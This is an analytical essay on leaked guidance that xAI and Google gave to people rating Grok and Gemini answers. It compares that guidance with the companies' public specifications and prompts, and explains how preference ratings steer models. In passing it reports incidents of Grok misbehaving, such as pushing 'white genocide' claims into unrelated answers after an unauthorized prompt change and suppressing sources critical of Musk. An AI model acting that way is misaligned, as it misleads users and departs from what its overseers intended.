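Google's skip rule is harder to read as a specification. It covers which prompts contractors should rate, and nothing in the published wording specifies what Gemini should answer. Someone could infer that Google gave medical accuracy too low a priority, but it presumably did not want Gemini to give wrong answers about heart drugs.

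### The guidance as quality work or correction

One xAI tutor told Business Insider that the work was normal. There is a good case for this view, because a company that asks people to rate political answers has to tell them what a good answer looks like. Otherwise, each rater will apply their own politics, and the average rating will depend on whom the company hired.

Otto Kässi, an economist who studies online labor markets, saw the guidance as a way for xAI to differentiate its product. xAI entered a market in which ChatGPT was already well known, and a chatbot that answered political questions differently gave some customers a reason to switch. On Kässi's reading, xAI didn't need any political conviction to issue the guidance, but the guidance still described how the company wanted Grok to answer, since xAI couldn't sell Grok as different without trying to make it different.

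Musk has given a more ambitious justification. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, the month of Business Insider's report, he described Grok as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", even when the truth conflicts with political correctness (RNZ, 2025). *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both* (Lee, 2025) recounts an earlier exchange in which the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of Grok's "woke" answers. Musk blamed the internet text Grok had learned from, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". If he was right about the cause, the tutors were removing a slant that nobody at xAI had chosen.

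Meta made a similar claim that April in a note accompanying its Llama 4 models. It said that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and that it wanted to remove the bias. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) cites experts who thought Meta was mainly catering to the political right. They may be right about the motive, but a company can fix a real fault for self-interested reasons.

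There is a good deal of evidence that the fault is real. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, reviews more than a dozen studies and concludes that most leading models lean left, mildly or strongly, on polarized topics. He concedes that many of the studies used poor methods, especially those that gave chatbots multiple-choice questionnaires written for people. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) expands on this objection. A questionnaire that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" rules out a balanced answer, so the lean it measures may come from the format. When the same researchers let a model answer 84 prompts freely, it gave neutral replies that covered several perspectives.

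Studies that avoid questionnaires still find a lean. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, took questions on 20 contested American issues from Reddit posts, had five models answer them, and asked 7,434 people to rate the answers without knowing which model had written them. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than the conservative side. Grok's did not show this overall lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the liberal lean extended to natural conversations. It scored each model by the percentage of its answers that most judges called liberal minus the percentage they called conservative, and the models compared with OpenAI's GPT scored between 12.5 and 23.5 points. These results make it reasonable to think that xAI had something to correct, though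 they don't show how far Grok leaned in 2024.

Users also seem to like even-handed political answers. Stray and colleagues tested replies containing a short paragraph for each side. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people approved of these replies almost as much as they did of replies that took their own side. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, political scientist Andrew Hall and his coauthors found that users considered answers less biased and of higher quality when models were prompted to be neutral. One such answer gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. A company could therefore tell raters to mark down one-sided answers just to make a better product.

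The same defense applies to Google. Coyne mainly recommends that companies split rating into separate dimensions and decide what kind of rater each one needs. Google took a step in this direction when it told contractors to rate only the parts they understood. The other step would be to give the remaining parts to someone qualified.

Critics of the correction argument deny that the lean is a fault. Lee argues that a model trained on credible papers about climate change or vaccines will give true answers that some conservatives dislike. In his view, xAI can remove those answers only by restricting what Grok draws on or by spinning the facts. He contrasts this with Google's problem in February 2024, when Gemini produced pictures of female popes and Black Nazis. Google's remedy, he says, was to train Gemini on better and more diverse data, whereas xAI had to make Grok withhold what it had already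 learned.

This is convincing for climate change and vaccines, but less so for some of the subjects xAI gave its tutors. Lee includes the measurable benefits of diversity programs among the facts a well-read model will report, but researchers disagree about those benefits much more than they do about vaccines. And even if a quota has good effects, whether Disney should have one is partly a question of fairness, which research cannot settle.

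Hagendorff goes further in his criticism, arguing that training a model to be harmless and honest necessarily makes it lean left, because developers teach it to avoid harm, treat people fairly and respect expert consensus. Conservatives, he says, care about these things too but also value loyalty, authority and the sacred, which developers leave out. He therefore thinks people who want to remove the lean are arguing against the purpose of the training.

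A defender of xAI could accept most of this and still argue that mainstream models are partisan too if their developers trained them on one side's moral priorities, and that xAI has as much right to choose different priorities. Hagendorff answers that the left's priorities are better, citing research that links conservatism to rigid thinking and right-wing government to worse health and more conflict. Many conservatives would dispute that research or his selection of it. Either way, the disagreement is now about which values a chatbot should have rather than whether Grok was biased.

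### Whether one principle can produce all of xAI's verdicts

If xAI was correcting a bias, the verdicts in its onboarding document should follow from some standard other than whether conservatives will like them. Three of the instructions are hard to reconcile. On the border crisis, xAI asked for viewpoints of equal value. On racism against white people, it wanted a firm yes and rejected a qualified answer. It also told tutors that Grok should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Giving the two sides of the border debate equal value looks like such a claim, and the instruction on racism leaves out the view of scholars who define racism differently.

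The conflict alone does not prove bad faith. Razeghi points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) that people can follow the same principle and reach different reasonable judgments in different cases, because a general principle doesn't determine which features of a case matter. Judges have the same difficulty when they apply laws.

The best defense of xAI is that it was separating questions of value from questions of fact. Stray and colleagues define neutrality in a similar way, asking for balance on whether to tax carbon but not on whether the climate is changing. Under a corresponding principle, Grok would present both sides when people disagree about values and answer plainly when there is a correct answer.

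How many people a country should admit and how strictly it should police its border are questions of value, so Grok should give both sides. Whether white people can be the targets of racism has a correct answer if "racism" has its everyday meaning. The warning about false balance then applies only to questions of fact like this one. The same principle also explains the Disney example, because Grok had endorsed one side of a dispute about values when it praised "meaningful representation".

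So one principle can produce all the verdicts, but somebody first has to decide whether each question is one of fact or judgment. "Border crisis" involves both. The number of illegal crossings in a given year is a fact, while calling it a crisis involves a judgment about how much it matters. A tutor who gave the two sides equal value throughout would also give equal value to their competing claims about the numbers, which the principle forbids.

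The racism example is more difficult for xAI, which chose one of two competing definitions when it treated the matter as settled. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of articles in Musk's online encyclopedia and its older rival, uses "neutrality" to mean presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones or stating seriously contested assertions as facts. This standard allows unequal treatment, but to justify the hard yes under it, xAI would have to say that the scholars' definition is a fringe view. That is plausible if the comparison is with how most Americans use the word, but much less so if it is with how sociologists do.

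Another defense of the guidance is that xAI objected to evasion. Chatbots often open with so many qualifications that they never answer an awkward question. xAI may have wanted Grok to say yes first and not have minded if it then mentioned the other definition. The published accounts are too brief to rule this out.

The tutors faced the same problem whenever a question wasn't among the examples. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often written principles fail to settle which of two answers is better. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from two public collections of rated answers, applying 21 principles separately, of the kind a company might give its raters. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and in others no principle favored either answer. Someone still had to choose in all these cases, and the final rating doesn't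 record why they made that choice.

Buyl and colleagues also count which principle takes priority when two conflict, and an outsider with xAI's complete document could do the same. If the warning about false balance took priority whenever the plain answer would please conservatives, and the warning about imposing opinions took priority whenever it would please liberals, that would be strong evidence of a political preference. A few plain answers that annoy conservatives, such as that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, would be evidence against one. The reported examples include none, though they are only a selection. The document as reported is therefore compatible with both a correction and a political stance, but the racism verdict somewhat favors the political reading because xAI picked a side in the dispute over the definition.

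### The guidance as a record of how the work is run

Data workers rarely claim to know what a developer intends. One worker at the staffing firm Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that no one would explain the purpose of the metrics used to assess them. Only 14 percent of the workers surveyed thought it was completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. The organizers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. Still, the interviews suggest reasons for a rule like Google's that are unrelated to how Gemini should answer.

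Time is the most obvious pressure on raters. A Digitive contractor working for GlobalLogic called the estimated time per task "the almighty driver". Another recalled a manager of Google's rating projects warning workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the contract was not yet secure. A worker at Telus, another vendor, said the company paid only for the estimated time, so anyone who took ten minutes over a five-minute task was not paid for the other five.

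Workers under this sort of pressure have a reason to avoid slow tasks. In the survey, more than 60 percent said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the time was too short, and 33 percent said they did so frequently every week. If GlobalLogic's contractors behaved similarly, some of them may have used "critical expertise" as an excuse to skip a long question about tax law. A manager who noticed this could have wanted to remove the excuse. No outlet reports that Google changed the rule for this reason, but it would explain the change even if no one at Google had a view about amateur ratings of medical answers.

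Vendors' use of expertise supports this interpretation. One worker with a PhD said their employer had wanted experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A former worker at the platform Outlier said someone who didn't know the subject had marked them down on a business question. A manager advised them to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing. If a vendor makes so little use of its experts, sending skipped prompts to a better-qualified person may never have been a serious option. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that Google's raters had previously passed such prompts to someone more knowledgeable, but the published wording of the old rule includes only an instruction to skip them.

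The size of the rating workforce makes the instructions worse. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often seemed thrown together, with three or four revisions in quick succession. An odd sentence in a leaked document from such a system could be deliberate policy or a hurried fix that someone replaced the following week.

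This argument has limits even at Google. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas complained that raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw. Calculating an accuracy rate requires deciding which ratings are correct, so someone at Google or GlobalLogic had decided what at least some of the answers should look like. If those decisions leaked, they would provide some evidence of intended behavior.

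The argument is weaker still for xAI's onboarding document, because telling tutors to prefer a hard yes about racism saves no time or money. Working conditions matter mainly because they affect how faithfully tutors apply what they read. A tutor in a hurry may see the word "diversity" and mark the answer down without checking whether Grok endorsed anything. Even when the principles that Buyl and colleagues tested agreed on the better answer, human raters chose the other one about 29 percent of the time in one collection and 14 percent in the other. These raters had not worked from that list of principles, so the figures overstate how often people disobey instructions, but they do show how far ratings can differ from reasonable-sounding principles.

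### Four disputed questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, and new findings will not resolve it. The rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

How to read the guidance depends partly on what the companies had already said in public. If xAI had openly announced the same preferences, its tutors were carrying out a known policy, and the leak mainly added examples. If xAI had publicly promised neutrality while its guidance favored one side, Mittelstadt's description fits better than Musk's.

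Snoswell's account assumes that ratings change the model, whereas Google denies that they directly affect its algorithms. If a company uses ratings only to measure its model, the guidance did not directly shape the model's answers.

The guidance xAI gave its tutors can be compared with how Grok later behaved. A correction should move a left-leaning chatbot closer to the middle and then stop, whereas training for a political stance should move it further right, at least on the subjects in the examples. A change to the system prompt could also have produced either result, so it matters when any change in Grok's behavior occurred.

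Google's defense of its rule assumes that raters who don't know a subject can still judge an answer's style separately from its accuracy. If they can't, the rule made the data worse, regardless of why Google introduced it.

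## What the companies had said in public

Before reporters obtained the rating guidance, xAI and Google had both described how their chatbots should answer, but they had said much less about the people who rated the answers. Both have published more since, so a fair comparison sets each leaked rule against what was public when that rule came out.

### What xAI had said by February 2025

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 with an announcement that promised wit, a rebellious streak and answers to "spicy questions" that most other chatbots refused. The company also said that AI tools should be useful to people of all backgrounds and political views. It did not explain how Grok should answer when those people disagree.

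In December 2023, when users complained that Grok leaned left, Musk promised immediate action to move it closer to political neutrality. In February 2025, he presented Grok 3 as a truth-seeking AI that would not defer to political correctness. Rumage quotes him as saying that xAI aims for "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not".

Neutrality and truth-seeking can conflict. If someone asks whether rent control works, a neutral chatbot would set out the arguments on each side, while a truth-seeking one might answer that most economists think it reduces the supply of housing. Musk's statements don't settle which aim should take priority, so they are little help in working out how Grok should handle a particular question.

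xAI also had an acceptable use policy, which told users what they may not do with Grok. They may not make pornographic depictions of real people, for example, or sexualize children. It is reasonable to infer that xAI did not want Grok to help with either. But a rule for users leaves open what the chatbot should do when somebody breaks it, and this policy had nothing to do with political answers.

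In the same month as the leak, the public learned that Grok had been disregarding sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, because of another instruction that xAI had not announced. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that the company attributed the instruction to one employee. If that is right, the instruction is poor evidence of what xAI wanted, even though it was in Grok's system prompt. It would be harder for xAI to attribute the onboarding document to one employee, because five workers described it as required reading.

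### What Google had said by December 2024

Google had published much more. On July 25, 2024, five months before TechCrunch reported the skip rule, Google released a set of documents on how Gemini should behave. According to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024), the documents followed a series of embarrassing incidents in which Google's AI summaries had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza.

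Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid. One is factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and the first example is medical information that conflicts with established consensus. Gemini's hypothetical answer telling a patient with a heart rhythm disorder that clarithromycin was safe would break this policy. Google had already said in public that it wanted accurate medical answers, and the skip rule doesn't show that it wanted anything else. The leak revealed that some of the people checking Gemini's answers might not notice when an answer broke the policy.

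Another of the six is sexually explicit material. A GlobalLogic contractor who called a response with nudity and bondage a serious safety breach was applying a public standard.

The guidelines cover what Gemini should not do, while Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes how it should respond to sample prompts. If a user asks which of the Dakotas is better, Gemini should say that opinions differ and offer a range of information. If a user asks for a letter on how lower taxes help communities, Gemini should simply write it. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should warmly explain why the claim is false, then mention that some people believe it and give their popular arguments.

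Google's moon landing example deals with the same problem as xAI's warning to tutors about false balance. Google's version is more useful to an outsider because it describes what a good answer contains and in what order, so a critic could test Gemini on the question right away.

Google has revised this page, so some of it may not predate the skip rule. Axios described a 2024 example in which a user asks who to vote for in the next US presidential election, and Gemini should decline and refer the user to Google's search engine. That example was gone by August 2026. But the general policy on political questions was in place from the start. Manyika and Hsiao, both senior executives at Google, wrote in *An overview of the Gemini app* in July 2024 that Gemini should give multiple perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one, and should not endorse a view on controversial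 issues.

Their overview was also the fullest public account of what Google did with human judgments. They explained that Google trains a reward model on responses that people have rated against one another, and that evaluators' feedback "becomes part of the Gemini learning process". In December Google told reporters that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the executives meant evaluators other than GlobalLogic's contractors.

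Manyika and Hsiao did not say who the evaluators were, what instructions they had, or whether they needed to know the subject. Google's Prohibited Use Policy does not cover these points either, because it sets rules for Gemini's users.

### Ten reported rules and the public record

The table compares ten of the reported rules with the closest public text. "Implied" means a careful reader could have guessed the rule from what the company or its owner had said.

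| Reported rule | Reported | Public record | Closest public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI:** work on "political neutrality" in Grok's answers | February 2025 | Stated | Musk's promise to move Grok closer to neutral, December 2023 |
| **xAI:** look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" | February 2025 | Implied | Musk's complaint about "woke nonsense" in the training text, December 2023 |
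| **xAI:** do not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias | February 2025 | Implied | Launch announcement on users of all political views, November 2023 |
| **xAI:** do not claim that both sides have merit when they do not | February 2025 | Implied | Musk on truth-seeking at the launch of Grok 3, February 2025 |
| **xAI:** avoid racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism unless the user raises them | February 2025 | Absent | None |
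| **xAI:** give "a hard yes" on whether people can be racist against white people | February 2025 | Absent, then arguably contradicted | xAI's statement on an unauthorized prompt change, May 2025 |
| **xAI:** flag sexual material involving children | September 2025 | Stated, but as a rule for users | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 |
| **xAI:** label sexual images that workers used to skip | February 2026 | Implied | Release of the companion Ani, July 2025 |
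| **Google:** rate prompts outside your expertise as far as you understand them | December 2024 | Absent | Manyika and Hsiao on evaluators, July 2024 |
| **Google:** choose the better of two answers, one from Gemini and one from Claude | December 2024 | Implied | Manyika and Hsiao on rating responses against one another, July 2024 |

Anyone who followed Musk would have expected most of xAI's general principles. The specific verdicts were new, as was the rule on subjects the user had not raised. Broad aims are easier to announce than worked examples, which commit a company to answers that some customers will dislike.

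xAI's change on sexual material took effect by the summer of 2025 without an announcement. When The Washington Post described it in February 2026, people had been flirting with Ani for months. The product had already shown that xAI accepted sexual content, so the report mostly added how the company had prepared its staff and why. Gemini's users did not have to infer Google's position, because Google had stated in writing that it ruled out pornography and erotic content.

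#### The verdict on racism against white people

The public statements xAI and Musk had made about Grok by January 2025 did not determine its intended answer to this question, so the entry is "absent" and not "implied". A reader who relied on the promise of neutrality could reasonably have expected Grok to explain both definitions of racism, while one who relied on Musk's remarks about political correctness could reasonably have expected a plain yes.

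The possible contradiction came three months later. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X by telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized campaign of killing. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorization to direct Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", and that this violated its internal policies and core values.

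A hard yes on racism against white people also looks like a specific response on a political topic. xAI could consistently answer that it objected to an unauthorized change, while its own managers had approved the onboarding document, or that the question about racism has a factual answer and is therefore not political. But in the wording of its statement, xAI condemned something that its tutors' instructions reportedly required, and nobody outside the company could consult the internal policies it cited.

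#### Subjects that the user did not raise

Keeping this rule private also worked against xAI in the South African episode of May 2025. The company had reportedly told tutors that Grok should not bring up racism and similar subjects unprompted. Answering a question about baseball with a paragraph on the killing of white farmers plainly breaks such a rule. If the rule had been public, outsiders could have concluded at once that Grok was malfunctioning by xAI's own standard. Instead, they had to decide whether to believe the company's explanation.

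That works in xAI's favor, and it's a reason not to assume that every undisclosed rule would have embarrassed the company if published. Google has a mild public equivalent. It says Gemini should not add new information or value judgments when a user asks it to summarize an uploaded article on climate change.

#### The skip rule and the experts

Manyika and Hsiao wrote that the example answers Gemini learns to imitate are "typically either written by experts or generated by a model and reviewed by experts". A reader could easily conclude that experts check Gemini's training material in general. Five months later, Google was asking people without expertise to rate answers on specialized subjects.

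The leaked guidance does not contradict Google's overview. The sentence about experts covers only the answers that Gemini imitates, while most of GlobalLogic's contractors were apparently scoring answers that Gemini had already produced. Google also wrote "typically", which allows exceptions. Still, the overview gave a false impression by mentioning expertise only for the stage where Google used experts. The leak corrected that impression by showing that Google did not insist on experts for scoring.

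### The prompts xAI published from May 2025

After the South African episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the first published version for X, the company told Grok to be extremely skeptical and to hold only to its core beliefs of "truth-seeking and neutrality". This was the first time xAI had put both of Musk's aims into an instruction the public could read, though it still did not rank them.

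The prompts soon became more specific. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Snoswell gives the rest of the sentence, which required such claims to be well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described complaints about the accompanying line on media bias. Unlike in February, users who disliked an answer could now point to the wording that might have caused it.

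Later that year xAI instructed Grok 4 to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user asks a subjective political question and tries to force a particular format or a partisan response. Chan (2026) notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that xAI included the line in the prompt for its own chat product but left it out of the prompt for the API, which other businesses use to build on Grok.

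These texts make it more believable that the onboarding document records what xAI wanted. The non-partisan line resembles the rule against imposing opinions, and the July line would suit a company that wanted a firm yes where others hedge. But nothing in the tutors' reported instructions matches the line about media bias, and no publicly known prompt tells Grok not to mention racism unless the user does.

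A published prompt also can't replace the rating guidance, because it doesn't show what Grok learned from the tutors' scores. This matters most for businesses that use the API. The non-partisan line is absent there, so how Grok discusses politics depends on its training and any instructions the business adds.

xAI was more open about its prompts than its larger rivals were. In March 2026, Chan found that xAI published the prompts for its chat assistant, its X account and its API, and that Anthropic published the prompts for its apps. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published none.

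### Who publishes a specification

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared companies' model specifications in November 2025. It wrote "No detailed specification available" for both Grok and Gemini, as it did for Meta's Llama and the three Chinese models in the comparison. The institute gave no grade for this, so its criticism is only implied. It printed the European Union's requirements for specifications alongside, presumably as its standard.

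The finding is fair to xAI, which had published prompts and slogans, but a little harsh on Google. The institute described at some length Anthropic's published principles for Claude, a 2023 document of about 1,200 words. Google's guidelines and its page of sample prompts are together longer than that, and Google says it is training Gemini to follow them. They don't cover what Gemini should do when two of the principles conflict. The institute pointed out the same defect in the 2023 Anthropic document, which left Claude to balance the principles for itself.

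The institute described OpenAI's Model Spec, which it put at about 28,000 words, as a public rulebook that OpenAI's raters follow when they compare answers. If so, OpenAI has already published much of the kind of information that a reporter could get about xAI only through a leak. The Spec also contains graded examples. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI accepts an answer that provides the plan and rejects one that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically. xAI's verdict on the Disney answer was the same kind of example, but xAI showed it only to tutors.

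OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". The company also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. It admits that the Spec does not contain every internal policy distinction, so OpenAI's raters may well have further instructions that outsiders have not seen. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list with a constitution that explains its principles in much more detail.

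Even these companies mainly publish the standard rather than the instructions they give workers. For its December 2025 transparency index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models assessed, among other things, whether companies disclose the instructions they give to the people who create or annotate their training data. The *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero on this question because the center found no information. xAI also scored zero on disclosing who those people were and how it paid them.

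Google also scored zero, but it had replied. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company cites industry guidance that it should give data workers "verified instructions and/or training materials". The graders noted that this describes general good practice and does not disclose the instructions.

Google also said it will not name its sources of human-made data because attackers could use the details to reconstruct or manipulate Gemini's training data. This concern has some merit when disclosure would identify a company's datasets and vendors. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from learning that raters should not skip questions about cardiology.

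### The European Code of Practice

Since 2025, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has given developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to send regulators a report on each of its most capable models. The report must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt.

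Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the requirement on specifications, so both companies accepted that requirement. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published under xAI's new name, SpacexAI, the company answered "No" when asked whether it had signed a code with commitments on copyright.

Companies send the reports to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and the public can't normally read them. Companies only have to publish summaries when these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. Regulators may therefore already hold specifications for Grok and Gemini that the public hasn't seen.

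Those specifications probably would not contain much of what the leaks revealed. Chan, who works at the research institute GovAI, argues that the Code requires companies to describe intended behavior only if it bears significantly on systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control over a model. On this view, xAI would have to explain whether Grok may discuss how nerve agents work, but would not have to mention Disney. Political instructions might count if they affected the risk that a model manipulates people on a large scale, and Chan suggests that Grok's non-partisan line could reduce that risk. His interpretation is not binding, and the AI Office could ask for more.

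He also suggests that regulators can look outside a company's specification for signs of something it may have left out by mistake or through carelessness. One sign he lists is how the company generates and filters its training data, which can indicate the traits it wants the model to have. Instructions to raters fit that description well. If the AI Office had both a specification for Grok in which xAI promised neutrality and the February 2025 article, it would have good grounds to ask xAI how it reconciles the two.

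Chan thinks a company might try to submit its system prompt as its specification. He places Grok 4's prompt between the vaguest documents and OpenAI's because it names specific requests Grok must refuse, such as help with ransomware, but gives no examples or detailed explanations.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

xAI (2026) set out its approach to serious risks in a framework that took effect on June 30. It repeats that the company wants "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", and promises to train Grok against deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. xAI trains Grok to decline harmful requests, and uses system prompts to enforce what it calls its basic refusal policy. There is nothing in it about political neutrality, tutors or how they should rate answers.

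The framework includes the sentence "xAI's objective is for our models to comply with their training." In context, this is about resisting users who try to trick Grok into dropping its safeguards. As a definition of intended behavior, it is circular, because the reader would have to know what the training rewards, and tutors learn that from documents xAI doesn't publish.

In its August 2026 training summary, which follows an EU template, SpacexAI says that its employees and tutors create training data where suitable data does not already exist, and that tutors used the company's own models to produce text and audio conversations for Grok. The summary does not include the instructions tutors follow, and the template does not seem to require them.

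Google's disclosures are broader but contain equally little about raters. In its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, the company says it uses further training to align its models with its content safety policies, including those on medical information. It praises its "world-class human experts" for overseeing its most advanced systems and counts more than 350 exercises in which a specialist team tried to provoke harmful output. The report does not mention the contractors who score ordinary answers.

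Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from the same month, describes tests of whether Gemini refuses requests in an objective tone and how often it refuses without good reason, which suggests that Google cares about both. Google ran these tests automatically, without human raters. None of the listed safety tests measures political balance, even though Google tells the public that Gemini should give a range of views.

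The older Gemini pages are still the closest thing Google has to a specification. In August 2026, Google still had the policy guidelines online in almost the same words as in 2024, and *An overview of the Gemini app* was still dated July 25, 2024. On the page with the sample prompts, Google says that it depends on "a global network of raters to help train and test Gemini". In its May 2026 privacy notice, Google warns users who might type in something confidential that some of the people who review their data are "trained reviewers from our service providers", but does not describe the training.

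## Whether ratings change the model

Google defends its skip rule partly by claiming that ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms. By September 2025 the company had widened this claim to "algorithms or models", in a statement to the Guardian reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). The word "directly" still allows for indirect effects, since a rating can train a reward model that then trains the chatbot, or help the company choose which version to release.

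### From raters' choices to a changed model

A reward model gives each answer a number, called its reward. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with this probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) writes the same probability as exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

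Engineers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Post-training then shifts the chatbot toward answers with high rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behavior, because otherwise the chatbot may drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates. In the ideal case, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

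As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot can answer a contested question only with an unqualified yes or with an explanation of the competing definitions. The guidance favors the unqualified yes, as xAI's "hard yes" example did, and tutors prefer it 9 times in 10. The reward gap that fits their choices is ln 9, or about 2.2, because the formula then gives 0.9.

Before training, the chatbot gave the unqualified answer 20 percent of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. With a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies those odds by exp(ln 9), or 9. After training, the odds are 9 to 4, so the chatbot gives the unqualified answer about 69 percent of the time.

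The result depends heavily on how consistently tutors follow the guidance. If half of them overlook the instruction and choose at random, the unqualified answer wins only 7 comparisons in 10, and the chatbot ends up giving it about 37 percent of the time. The penalty weight matters just as much. If all the tutors follow the guidance, the chatbot gives the unqualified answer 43 percent of the time with a weight of 2 and 95 percent with a weight of 0.5. An outsider with xAI's complete onboarding document would still need to know the penalty weight and how consistently tutors follow the guidance to calculate how far it would move Grok.

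Real training is messier because a chatbot has countless possible answers, engineers usually stop before reaching the ideal result, and the reward model's scores for one question are influenced by comparisons on many others. The formula also doesn't distinguish a preference for a true answer from a preference for a confident false one, so raters' mistakes affect the chatbot in the same way as their good judgments.

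Raters' choices can also be used long after they make them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* describes a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human feedback and used in place of human raters. For each pair of answers, the model calculated the probability above, and a random draw weighted by that probability decided the winner. The researchers used this simulated rater to train smaller models on 200,000 prompts.

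### How measurement can steer

Suppose instead that a company uses its ratings only to compare versions, not for training. Raters compare answers from the current model and a possible replacement, and the replacement wins 54 percent of 2,000 comparisons. If the two were equally good, the expected result would be 50 percent, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The replacement's result is about 3.6 standard errors above 50 percent. Chance alone would produce a lead that large less than once in 5,000 tries, so the company will probably release the replacement unless something else counts against it.

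The tutors in the earlier illustration would produce this result if the current model gave the unqualified answer 20 percent of the time and the candidate gave it 30 percent of the time. When both models give the same kind of answer, each wins half the time. When they differ, the unqualified answer wins 9 times in 10. The candidate's overall win rate is 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 54 percent. Releasing it makes the unqualified answer more common, even though neither model was trained on the ratings. Five such releases would raise the share of unqualified answers from 20 to 70 percent, about as far as training on the preferences raised it in one step.

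Steering a model through measurement is slower and less reliable than training it, because raters can only choose among the candidates that engineers give them. It also works poorly for rare subjects. If only a tenth of the 2,000 prompts raised questions of this kind and the models were otherwise equal, the candidate's expected win rate would be 50.4 percent, too close to even to distinguish from chance. Measurement has the most influence on features that appear in nearly every answer, such as length, tone and layout. These are mostly the features that Google says its raters can judge without expertise.

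Google has published a comparison of this type for Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. According to *Gemma* (2024), the company sent its final release candidates to human raters, who compared them with a model from the French company Mistral on about 1,000 prompts. The larger Gemma won 61.2 percent of the time and the smaller one 45 percent. Google released both, so losing a comparison doesn't always stop a release, though the smaller Gemma was compared with a model several times its size.

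xAI ran a test on its users. From November 1 to 14, 2025, it quietly gave some of them early versions of Grok 4.1, and they preferred the new model 64.78 percent of the time, according to The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast*. These users had presumably never seen the tutors' guidance. The more xAI relies on such tests when it chooses a model, the less the onboarding document matters at that stage.

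### What Google has disclosed about Gemini

Google described how it trained Gemini on human preferences in its first technical report on the model, *Gemini* (2023). Human raters compared possible answers or commented on single ones. Google trained reward models to match the raters' preferences "as closely as possible", then used those models to train Gemini. It repeated this cycle, collecting new data to improve the reward models as Gemini improved.

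Raters also measured the results by comparing two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each, scoring single answers for certain abilities, and checking whether Gemini had followed each instruction in a complicated prompt. Google therefore used human judgments in both of the ways described above, and its report distinguishes between them.

Later documents show that Google kept using ratings in training. The Gemma researchers trained their own reward model on pairs of answers that raters had compared, "similarly to Gemini". *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes safety training in which people give feedback on answers, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from their choices and supplies part of the score used to train Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the post-training data, and Google (2026) lists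 it again in a July summary of Gemini's training data.

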